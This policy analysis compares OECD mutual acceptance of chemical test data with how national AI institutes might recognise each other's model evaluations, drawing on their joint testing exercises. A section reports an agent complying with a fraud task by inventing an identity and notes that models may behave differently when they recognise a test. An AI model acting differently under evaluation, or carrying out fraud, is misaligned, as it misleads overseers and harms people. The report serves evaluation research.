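Chemicals regulators rely on one another's test data, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), which is legally binding, requires member countries to accept each other's safety studies if the laboratories used agreed test methods and followed agreed rules on how to run and record a study. Aviation authorities go further and rely on one another's judgement that a design is safe.

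This system, known as Mutual Acceptance of Data, covers laboratory and field tests of pesticides, industrial chemicals, cosmetics, food additives and medicines, but not trials on people.

### When a government has to accept a study

Suppose a Japanese company develops a pesticide and pays a laboratory in Osaka to test it on rats. If the company later wants to sell the pesticide in Canada, Canadian officials must accept the rat study if it meets three conditions set by the OECD. The laboratory must have followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. Japanese officials must have inspected the laboratory, and Japan's inspection programme must have passed an OECD evaluation.

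The Test Guidelines contain more than 160 methods for testing such things as whether a chemical harms health or how it breaks down in the environment. The OECD has amended them almost every year. Each government still chooses which tests a company must submit, so Canada could ask for a study that Japan doesn't require.

Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules for how laboratories plan, record and archive studies. One scientist, the study director, signs a written plan before the work starts and takes responsibility for the final report. Staff record each observation promptly and sign or initial it. Anyone who corrects a figure must leave the original visible and record the date and reason for the change. Quality assurance staff who took no part in the study check the report against the raw data. The laboratory archives the plan, the data, the report and, for all but short studies, a sample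 of each batch of the chemical tested. An inspector who doubts an average weight in the report should be able to check it against the entry for each rat, even years later.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for radio laboratories, is mainly about whether a laboratory can do certain tests competently. Good Laboratory Practice is more about whether an outsider can reconstruct a particular study, as a regulator in another country needs to do.

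The members agreed on national inspections in 1989. According to the Government of Canada, each country had to set up procedures for inspecting laboratories and auditing individual studies, and members had no duty to accept data from countries that did not. They therefore rely on each other's inspectors, much as American and European medicines regulators do for drug factories.

Regulators can stop relying on a study if they discover that it is false. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, reported in *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020) that a site run by the testing company LPT had lost its operating licence over suspected breaches of animal welfare rules. The media also reported that LPT had manipulated study results. Some LPT studies concerned the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2020, when fraud was only suspected, the European regulators reviewing glyphosate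 said they would reject LPT's studies if fraud was proven or if there were serious doubts about the company's procedures, according to Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020).

### How countries outside the OECD join

A country outside the OECD can join, but it has to accept other countries' data before they have to accept its own. During this stage, which the OECD calls provisional adherence, the country sets up an inspection programme, and its officials can attend training courses and observe evaluations of other countries. Three experts then visit to evaluate the programme. If the evaluation goes well, the OECD can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and obligations as a member. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have all become full adherents.

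A full adherent's inspection programme may not cover every product. If it doesn't cover cosmetics, for example, other countries don't have to accept its cosmetics studies. They also don't have to accept data from an OECD member whose inspection programme hasn't passed an OECD evaluation.

An AI arrangement could copy this order. Institutes that don't yet run models themselves could accept foreign data from the start and offer their own data after visitors have watched them run tests.

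### One rat study and two decisions

Titanium dioxide (E171 in Europe) is a white pigment that food companies add to icing, chewing gum and sauces. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no cause for concern in the existing evidence, but wanted better data on whether the pigment affected reproduction. Manufacturers paid for a large rat study that followed OECD guidelines, and later extended it to look for possible precancerous changes in the colon.

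Younes, Aquilina and colleagues (2021) reviewed the results for EFSA in *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive*. They found no effect on fertility or on the development of the young, even at the highest dose of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. They also found that the pigment hadn't caused the changes in the colon.

The manufacturers' association gave the same study to Britain's Food Standards Agency. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the agency, called the study well conducted in its *Statement on the safety of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) and agreed that it showed no harm to reproduction or development. The committee didn't ask for another rat study. Great Britain still allows E171 in food, but the European Union banned it in August 2022. Manufacturers in Northern Ireland have to follow the EU ban.

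The two sides disagreed mainly about DNA damage, which they assessed from other studies. Younes and colleagues concluded that titanium dioxide particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes. They couldn't identify a safe particle size or tell whether there was a safe dose, so they no longer considered E171 safe. British experts on mutations found little evidence of such damage in the few well-conducted studies and considered the risk low. They also complained that no high-quality study had both followed OECD guidelines and properly described the tiniest particles in food-grade pigment. Both sides could use the rat study produced with the agreed methods, but on DNA damage they had to weigh many inconsistent studies.

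The British committee then used the rat study to set a guidance value for how much people could safely eat. It divided the highest dose that did not harm the rats by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. That gave 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. In the same units, estimated average intake in Britain ranged from 3.3 to 11, depending on age, and intake among people who ate the most ranged from 9.1 to 26. Some children's estimated intake was well above the guidance value, but the committee still thought harm unlikely, partly because the estimates assumed that every food in the relevant categories contained the maximum reported amount.

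A country could accept the same study and the same guidance value and still decide differently because its people eat more of the pigment or because it is less willing to tolerate uncertainty. France banned E171 from January 2020 as a precaution, before EFSA had assessed the rat study.

Canada also still allows the pigment. Health Canada's *Titanium dioxide (TiO2) as a food additive* explains that its scientists gave most weight to studies in which animals ate the pigment in their food, as people do. They also had data that weren't available to EFSA, so the two weren't just interpreting the same evidence differently.

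### What the system saves

The estimate in the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, which uses data from 2016 to 2018, is a net saving of about €309.5 million a year. Pesticides account for roughly two-thirds of the gross savings. Companies introduced about 11 new pesticides a year, spent €21.5 million on testing each one, and sold it in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Based on surveys of the industry, the OECD assumed that without the system, each region after the first would refuse 35 percent of the data. The calculation is:

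11 pesticides × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 further regions = €206.9 million

Nobody can observe the 35 percent directly, because it describes what regulators would have refused without the system. The OECD considers it conservative. The pesticide saving would fall to about €59 million if regulators would have refused only 10 percent, and rise to about €591 million if they would have refused everything.

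The total covers the OECD's whole chemicals programme, which also standardises paperwork and helps companies predict toxicity without new tests. But avoided repeat tests make up about 97 percent of the savings before costs are subtracted.

The OECD also estimated that the programme spares 32,702 laboratory animals a year, 22,801 of them because laboratories don't have to repeat tests. These figures cover only new industrial chemicals. Testing a new pesticide costs more than 100 times as much as testing one of these, so the total is probably much higher.

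The money estimate leaves out medicines, cosmetics and the periodic reviews of older pesticides. On the cost side, it includes only €8.4 million for OECD staff and for national delegates' time and travel. It doesn't include the cost of inspecting laboratories or what laboratories spend to follow the rules.

Governments can also save time on reviewing data. Reviewing the full file on a new pesticide takes about 1.95 person-years, and officials estimated that starting from another country's review in the OECD's format saves 1.02 person-years. A government can use the other country's analysis without adopting its decision.

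For AI, the same calculation would give only a small saving today, because governments still seldom repeat each other's tests.

### What an AI study file would contain

An official in Canada can read a good chemical study and work out what happened to the rats tested in Osaka. An AI evaluator would need to provide a file that let officials abroad work out what happened when a model was tested. The table compares the chemical study with the AI evaluation file.

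| Part of the AI file | What the evaluator would record | Equivalent in a chemical study |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The danger and the kind of user in question | Purpose of the study |
| Model version | Exact version, settings and active safeguards | Identity, batch and purity of the chemical |
| Task set | Number, source, language and date of the tasks | Test method |
| Prompts and tools | Instructions, software and internet access | How the animals received the chemical |
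| Attempts | Tries per task and time allowed | Doses and duration |
| Transcripts | What the model wrote and did | Raw data |
| Scoring | Marking rules, any AI grader and human checks | Observations and calculations |
| Uncertainty | Likely range of the score and known weaknesses | Statistical analysis |

ISED recommends most of these items in its advice to evaluators. If another AI model marks the answers, for example, the evaluator should give that model's version and prompt, and say how far people checked its marking. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

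The number of attempts can change what a result means. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5 percent of its attempts. An attacker who can run it 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. An official who saw only the 5 percent figure might badly underestimate the danger.

Good Laboratory Practice would add a dated plan and a record of every departure from it. An evaluator who changed the marking rules after seeing the answers would have to record the change. The rules also call for a way to verify a chemical's identity when the company that wants it tested supplies the sample. AI evaluators need something similar, because they often reach the model through the developer's servers and can't tell whether the developer has changed it. The developer could keep an unchanged copy and give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of its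 weights. An inspector could later check both the copy and the version on sale against the fingerprint.

### One score under two national thresholds

Suppose CAISI, the American institute, gives a model 100 tasks that involve finding the mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the model solves 83. ISED uses the same score as an example and gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that another evaluator could elicit better performance from the model.

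Two countries accept CAISI's file. Country A requires extra safeguards for models that can solve at least 90 percent of such tasks. The whole range is below that, so Country A allows the release without them. Country B sets its threshold at 70 percent, perhaps because it has weaker controls on who can buy laboratory materials. The whole range is above 70, so Country B requires the safeguards. The two governments have made opposite decisions without retesting the model.

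A threshold of 80 percent would be harder to apply, because it falls inside the range. A developer who had to show that the model was below 80 would fail, and so would a regulator who had to show that it was above 80. Countries with the same data and threshold could therefore still disagree if they placed the burden of proof on different parties. They could also ask CAISI to test the model on more tasks. If the model kept solving 83 percent, about 700 tasks would be enough to put the whole range above 80. The new tasks would add to the first test instead of repeating it.

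The developer would still have to satisfy Country B's stricter rule or stay out of its market.

### Can officials judge a test they can't see?

Officials in Country B may want to read the 100 tasks before relying on the score. ISED thinks evaluators should be as open as possible, but gives reasons to keep some material from the public. Questions and answers about weapons could help someone build one, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because developers can train models on them or use them to generate similar training questions. ISED says evaluators would therefore have to withhold a large share of the test to reduce this risk substantially.

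The objection is that a regulator who can't see the tasks in an AI evaluation can't judge the data. The tasks might be too easy to reveal a real danger, the answer key might contain errors, or the grader might have accepted vague answers. This is less of a problem for chemicals regulators because the OECD publishes its test methods, so a Canadian official can look up how a laboratory in Osaka should have done a study.

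For sensitive tests, ISED suggests that evaluators publish how they created and checked the tasks, perhaps with harmless made-up examples. This would help an outsider understand the score, but probably isn't enough for a government to rely on the score, because the evaluator chooses what to describe.

Governments could instead share the full file among staff with security clearance. ISED says evaluators should tell different things to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers, who need details of any weaknesses to fix them. It suggests that members of the International Network could receive sensitive results securely. This would be easiest for the British and American institutes, which already work together. Each additional country would increase the risk of a leak, which could help attackers and spoil the test. Officials in Country B would also struggle to explain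 their decision in public if the main evidence was secret.

Country B could reduce the risk of a leak by sending a cleared expert to read the tasks at CAISI without taking copies, much as an inspector audits a chemical study at the laboratory. The expert would need to check only a sample. If CAISI had marked 10 of the 100 answers wrongly, an expert who checked 20 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one error.

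If CAISI didn't trust Country B with its tasks, Country B could send some of its own, as Kenya's institute did in a joint exercise. Country B's officials would know how hard and how dangerous their tasks were, and could mark the transcripts themselves. If the model did about as well on them as on CAISI's secret tasks, the officials would have some reason to believe the original score. But they would have to trust CAISI to keep their tasks secret, and the developer too if the test ran on its servers.

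## Would two evaluators get the same result from the same AI model?

A country that relies on CAISI's score for a model assumes that another good evaluator would have got roughly the same score. Government institutes have examined this assumption in three joint exercises organised by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. On simple written questions, their scores agreed closely once they had compared their software. For longer agent tests, the exercises never produced separate results from two institutes running the same test.

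### Three institutes and a maths test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on two public tests, one of school maths problems and one of reading comprehension. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and they knew these tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

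For the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The three teams' first scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points, with Singapore's the outlier at 89.9 percent. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. With these differences fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

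A foreign official who received only the 89.9 figure couldn't have found the fault. The three teams found it because they had all run the same test, met every week and could read each other's transcripts.

On reading comprehension, the scores still differed, with the Americans getting 82.7, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the British 73.3. The American team had spent longer improving its prompt, gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason before answering, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. In a proficiency test for radio laboratories, this would be a clear failure. Even with both teams' stated margins of error doubled, the En score for the American and British results would be 9.4, against a limit of 1. But neither team had made a mistake, because they had measured what the same model could do with different amounts of help.

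### Who marks the answers

The second exercise, which ended in February 2025, tested safeguards, specifically whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore's institute gave potentially harmful requests in ten languages to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and staff from the participating institutes then checked its judgements.

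The judge was often too lenient. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, it missed harmful information that the model gave after a warning. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from one model, the judge found 41 unacceptable and the Japanese annotators found 81. On those answers, an institute that relied on the judge would have reported about half as many failures as one that relied on people.

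Human reviewers didn't always agree either. The models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer too vague to be useful to a wrongdoer, but the French annotator disagreed. In South Korea, reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they read the same answer again.

The third exercise, in July 2025, had one part on fraud and leaks of private information and another on hacking. In the first part, two AI judges assessed everything an agent did during a task, and they disagreed with people more often than the judge in the earlier exercise did. Their disagreement rates were about 23 percent and 28 percent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an agent's actions are probably harder to judge than a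 single answer.

Even a simple total can depend on who calculates it. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), includes separate sections by Canada's and France's institutes. The Canadian institute reports a pass rate in English of 57.1 percent for one model and the French institute reports 60 percent, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable cases differently.

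### What changed the scores in hacking tests

The hacking part is the most useful for judging whether institutes could rely on each other, because the testers deliberately varied the test settings. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two downloadable models, called Model E and Model F in the report. In each task, the model had to find a short piece of hidden text, for example by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks came from two sets, Intercode, which had 79 tasks, and Cybench, which had 40 harder ones.

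The institutes began with a common baseline, in which the model had ten attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. It had tools for typing commands and for running Python programs. The institutes then changed one setting at a time and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each change.

| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on success |
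|---|---|---|
| Task set | Intercode or Cybench | By far the largest |
| Temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; little effect on Model F |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost none |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command tools | No significant effect |
| Prompt | Two versions that encouraged more reasoning | No significant effect |
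| Attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell for the first five, then levelled off |

The results depended heavily on the task set. With the basic prompt, Model E solved an average of 67.5 percent of the Intercode tasks and 10.5 percent of the Cybench tasks. If one institute tested the model's hacking ability with Intercode and another used Cybench, they could report these two figures and both be right. So governments would have to agree on the tasks first.

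The other settings may matter more than they appeared to in these tests. When the institutes removed the Python tool, Python was still installed, so the models often ran it by typing a command. The institutes also tried only two alternative prompts. Extra tokens didn't help Model E because it tended to repeat itself instead of trying something new, but a more capable model might make better use of them.

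The report also contradicts itself on temperature. The detailed analysis shows that Model E was sensitive to it, but the summary of key findings names Model F. The figures support the analysis, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures. A foreign institute that read only the summary would have been careful about temperature with the wrong model.

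### Did any two institutes run the same test?

Only the first exercise gives a direct comparison.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Can their results be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Yes, on maths and reading |
| February 2025 | Singapore in all languages; Japan and Australia in one each | Partly: same settings but slightly different computing environments |
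| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | No, because the variations changed the test |
| July 2025, hacking | United Kingdom, Australia, EU AI Office | No, because the results aren't separated by institute |

In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests, partly to see whether the computing environment affected the results. This is close to a proficiency test, but neither the summary nor the list of lessons in Vij and colleagues' report compares the two countries' scores with Singapore's.

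In the hacking tests, the institutes shared a baseline to keep their set-ups consistent. Seah and colleagues report the results by model, task set and setting. Dividing the work this way was sensible because the institutes wanted to study the settings, but the results can't show whether the British and Australian teams would have got the same score on the same day. A future exercise could test this with little extra work by having each institute run the baseline independently and publishing the scores side by side.

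### A score near a threshold

An institute can get a different result even when it repeats its own test. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E solved 39 tasks (49 percent) sometimes but not always, and Model F did the same on 45 (57 percent). With only one attempt per task, chance would have partly determined whether about half the tasks counted as solved.

Suppose a country requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 65 percent of the Intercode tasks. An institute runs the 79 tasks once and Model E solves 67.5 percent. The standard error, a measure of how far such a score typically is from the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind, is:

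√(0.675 × 0.325 / 79) ≈ 0.053, or about 5 percentage points

A second institute words its prompt differently, also runs the tasks once, and gets 62 percent. The results differ by only about four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. But only the first result is above the threshold, so only the first institute's government would require the safeguards.

The standard error partly reflects which 79 tasks are in the set. If both institutes use the same tasks, only variation between runs matters. With one of the prompts, Model E's scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. If its true average on these tasks were 67.5 percent and every institute's runs varied by that much, a single run would score below 65 percent about 29 percent of the time. Two institutes that each ran the test once would then reach opposite conclusions about 41 percent of the time. If each averaged ten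 runs, they would disagree about 8 percent of the time.

More runs wouldn't settle a disagreement caused by the prompt. The figures of 67.5 and 62 percent are Model E's averages over ten runs with each of two prompts. The statistical model, which combined both AI models and both task sets, found no significant effect from prompts in general, but a gap this large between ten-run averages on the same tasks probably wasn't due to chance. Two careful institutes using different prompts could therefore each repeat the test many times, become confident in their own figure and still get results on opposite sides of the threshold.

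They could avoid this by agreeing on the prompt in advance. Or they could both try several prompts and report the best result, which makes more sense if the government wants to know what a determined attacker could get from the model.

### How much do agent tests vary by chance?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found similar variation in a larger set of tests. It tested three downloadable models on 500 real software problems, running each combination of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6 points apart, depending on the combination. A 2-point improvement that a developer announces after one run might therefore be due to chance.

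Setting the temperature to zero should make a model give the same answer every time, but the scores still varied. Small rounding differences, which can arise for instance when the computer processes several requests together, can change a single word. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text. The model might then open a different file and try a different solution.

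The choice of scaffold affected scores much more than chance did. One model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5 percent of the problems on average with a simple scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, but only 34.9 percent with another scaffold, R2E-Gym. They tested only two scaffolds, so the usual gap may be smaller. Still, this is strong evidence that two evaluators need to use the same scaffold, or at least try each other's, before they compare scores. The Network's hacking exercise removed individual tools but didn't compare whole scaffolds.

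The evaluators also have to agree on what counts as success. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. A government worried about attackers, who can often try again, might want the highest figure, while a company that wants to automate its software repairs would care more about the lowest.

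The models in this study were much weaker than the leading ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. These models also often got different results on the same task under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make them fail. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability improved only slightly.

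Today's models are even more capable and may be more consistent on those tasks. But chance affects results most on tasks that a model solves about half the time. As models improve, evaluators will move to harder tasks to find the models' limits, and models will again solve many of those only some of the time.

### What a low score can mean

When a laboratory with working equipment measures weak emissions from a radio, the radio's emissions are weak, but a low score on an AI test may reflect the evaluator's work rather than the model's ability.

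In the hacking exercise, faults in the tests lowered some of the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". In the case Seah and colleagues describe, this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another task required the model to download a file that opened in an ordinary web browser but that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, so the faults didn't necessarily cause all those failures, but they may have made both models look weaker than they were.

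Model F also gave up in about 40 percent of its failed attempts with the basic prompt, and in 30 to 33 percent with a prompt that encouraged more reasoning. An evaluator with more time might have found a way to keep it going. Until someone does, no one can tell whether it would solve more tasks.

The company that runs the model for the evaluator can also affect the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 guide that different providers may run the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one compressed it to save computing power. The guide recommends first running a few tasks and checking the results against published scores. This works for a well-known test, but an institute with secret tasks about weapons may have no published score to check against.

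A high score is usually better evidence of ability, because the model has done the task. But it can be misleading, since the model may have looked up the answers on the internet or found a solution file left on the test computer. Evaluators can prevent online lookups by cutting off internet access, but then the model will fail tasks that need it. If one institute allows access and another doesn't, they could get different scores for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability to hack.

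A government that receives a low score from abroad would therefore need to know how hard the evaluator had tried to raise it. If the evaluator stopped improving its prompts while scores were still rising, the result shows only that the model is at least that capable. If several different scaffolds and much larger token budgets did not raise the score, it is more believable that the score is close to the model's limit.

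### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in its input suggests that it is being tested. In the fraud part of the third exercise, one task told an agent to invent a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, but described the task as an exercise with a fictional character and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases in 156 tasks for one model and at least five in 156 for the other. These cases were rare, though agents may sometimes have suspected a test without mentioning it.

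In this case, the agent may have complied only because it recognised the test and believed nobody would be harmed, which would make it look more dangerous than it would be in real use. A model could also be more careful when it suspects a test, and so look safer than it is. Evaluators can't correct for this by adjusting the score, because they don't know which way the error goes.

Some of the simulated tools in the exercise didn't work like the real ones. For example, a tool for searching GitHub, a website where programmers share code, didn't support a common type of search. The institutes concluded that more realistic tools would make agents less likely to notice the simulation. But realism also has dangers, as AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5 showed.

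Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, and the Network's guide recommends reporting any they find. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and the guide calls measuring this an open research problem.

Agreement between two institutes is weaker evidence than it seems. If both use the same artificial test network and the model recognises it as a test both times, their results will be wrong in the same way. When testing whether a model behaves well, a second institute would add more by building a different environment than by copying the first institute's exactly.

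### What the institutes have agreed so far

Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published the points they agreed on. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary". The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also estimate uncertainty, check their results for faults (for instance by reading transcripts), and consider different languages and cultures.

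The members also agreed that a test should fit its purpose, so a test of a model's maximum capability needs strong elicitation, and a test of ordinary use should resemble ordinary use. This explains the 9-point gap between the American and British reading scores in 2024 but doesn't remove it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several questions the members left open, including how much information evaluators should share and whether they should all use the same report template.

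The United States was drafting more detailed guidance at the same time. NIST AI 800-2, released as a draft in January 2026, covers how to choose automated tests, run them and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a 31 March deadline for comments and describes the practices as voluntary. The draft presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and the Princeton researchers wanted it to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. In a related publication, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 frontier models to try out statistical methods for measuring uncertainty.

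The Network's guide followed in July and builds on the NIST draft. It recommends several runs per task but leaves the number to the evaluator. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. With those records, the American, British and Singaporean teams could have traced the fault in the 2024 maths test much faster.

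The guide also tells evaluators not to improve their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. Otherwise the prompt may suit those particular tasks, and the score may exaggerate the model's general ability. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of the tasks for the final score, which would be 16 to 24 of Intercode's 79 tasks. A single run on 24 tasks would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, about twice that of a run on all 79. Evaluators who follow this advice will need much larger task sets to compare a model with a threshold.

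Two institutes could follow the whole guide and still get different scores, because it lets them choose their own prompts, settings and number of runs. It advises them to use the same marking rules when they compare models, but acknowledges that a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another.

Its scope is also narrow. It leaves out agent tests, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people (human uplift studies), assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, and newer "open-world" evaluations. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. So the most detailed method the ten members have agreed on covers the kind of test they ran in 2024, but only parts of the exercises they ran in 2025.

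According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

### How long does a result last?

Anthropic replaced its most capable model twice between June and November 2026. The Network finished its second international testing exercise in February 2025 and published the full report that June. At Anthropic's current pace, the tested model would have been replaced before the report came out.

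How useful an old result is for judging a new model depends on what the evaluators found. If they showed that the old model could plan a serious cyberattack, its successor probably can too, since developers rarely release a flagship model that is worse at difficult tasks. A foreign government could reasonably act on that finding before anyone tests the new version. A finding that the old model couldn't plan such an attack is a poor guide to what the new one can do.

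Results from safeguard tests may go out of date quickly. A developer may fix a weakness within days of hearing about it, so an old report of a successful attack may no longer hold. A report that testers failed to get past the safeguards may not hold for long either, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

A test result can go out of date even when the developer changes nothing. The same Devstral-2 model scored 34.9 percent with the R2E-Gym scaffold and 63.5 percent with a different one. If an evaluator had tested it only with R2E-Gym, and someone published the better scaffold a month later, the old score would have become a serious underestimate. Certificate maintenance under Common Criteria and the classification of aircraft design changes both start when the manufacturer alters the product. For AI, a new scaffold from an unrelated company could also be a reason to retest.

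The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this. Signatories must update their safety report on a model if they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, access to new tools and a major improvement in evaluation methods. Signatories must also send the AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed. These rules apply to developers' own reports and don't determine how long one government may rely on another's test, but a recognition agreement could use the same triggers.

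Six months would probably be too long as the only limit on accepting foreign test results. At the pace Anthropic releases models, a government could be relying on a test of a model two versions old.

The Network's guide notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. That is fairly easy with Llama 3.1, because anyone who has downloaded it can repeat the 2024 maths test on the same model. A foreign institute that doubted a result for Mythos 5.1 could repeat the test only if Anthropic had kept that version and was willing to give access.

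## Is a second test a waste or a safeguard?

A foreign institute that can repeat a test still has to decide whether doing so is worth the cost. Economists have found that countries usually trade more when they recognise each other's tests. But security researchers have found serious flaws in chips that evaluators had approved dozens of times. Those flaws are a reason not to rely on one evaluation, but they also suggest that repeating an evaluation may achieve very little.

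### How much recognition increases trade

Recognition should increase trade, because some manufacturers stay out of a market to avoid another round of testing.

Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, tested this with data on manufactured goods traded among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. They recorded when each pair of countries harmonised their rules for an industry or began to recognise each other's assessments, and measured how trade changed. Their model controlled for changes in each country's supply and demand in that industry, and for lasting features of each pair, such as distance.

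The effect of recognition depends on which products are eligible. Under the European Union's agreements with the United States and Canada, a radio made in Malaysia can be assessed once for sale in both the EU and the partner country. The agreements with Australia and New Zealand have restrictive rules of origin, so the same radio still has to be assessed separately for each market.

| Type of agreement | Trade between members | Members' imports from outside |
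|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation, per directive | Up 32% | Up 10% |
| Recognition open to outsiders' products | Up 89% | Up 118% |
| Recognition closed to outsiders' products | Up about tenfold | Down 38% |

Outsiders lose under a closed agreement because their competitors can get approval more cheaply. Developing countries lost more, with a fall of 39 percent, compared with 28 percent for rich ones.

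The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The tenfold increase may reflect how little the members had traded in those industries before. When Chen and Mattoo controlled for changes in each pair of countries' general relationship, the gains from open agreements fell to 38 percent for members and 29 percent for outsiders, while the loss from closed agreements grew to about 51 percent. Governments may also have signed agreements in industries where trade was already growing. The journal version, *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), also concludes that recognition generally promotes trade unless restrictive rules of origin apply.

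Orefice and colleagues studied regional trade agreements with a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the size of two economies and the distance between them. They found that mutual recognition increased trade more than harmonisation did, and attributed the difference to recognition of conformity assessment. Neither study measured whether recognition let more unsafe products through, so they don't show whether a second test is a useful safeguard.

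An AI agreement could exclude outsiders as the closed trade agreements did. If it covered only models developed in member countries, a Brazilian developer might face a separate test in each country while its American rivals needed only one. Members could avoid this by deciding which results to recognise based on who ran the test, regardless of where the developer is.

### What a second test is worth

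Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a test has probability m of missing it. A second institute then runs its own, equally good test. If the two tests' errors are independent, the probability that both miss the ability is m × m. When m is 30 percent, that is 9 percent.

In practice, an ability that one team finds hard to detect is probably hard for another team too. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both teams always miss the same things. The probability that both miss is:

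m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the chance of two unrelated misses, and the second is the extra chance from shared weaknesses. If ρ is 0.5, the total is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5 percent.

Subtracting this from m, the chance that a single test misses, shows how much the second test helps. The difference simplifies to (1 − ρ)m(1 − m). The second test can prevent a loss only if the danger is really there, which has probability q, and the loss from missing it is L. A second test therefore pays when:

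q(1 − ρ)m(1 − m)L > cost of the second test

For illustration, suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the danger is present, and missing it would cost $1 billion.

| Correlation between the tests' misses | Chance that both miss | Most that a second test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | $4.2 million |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | $2.1 million |
| 0.9 | 27.9% | $420,000 |
| 1 | 30% | Nothing |

If the second test costs $1 million, it is worth doing at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0.9. For a given correlation, a second test also adds little if the first was excellent, or if both are so poor that they nearly always miss.

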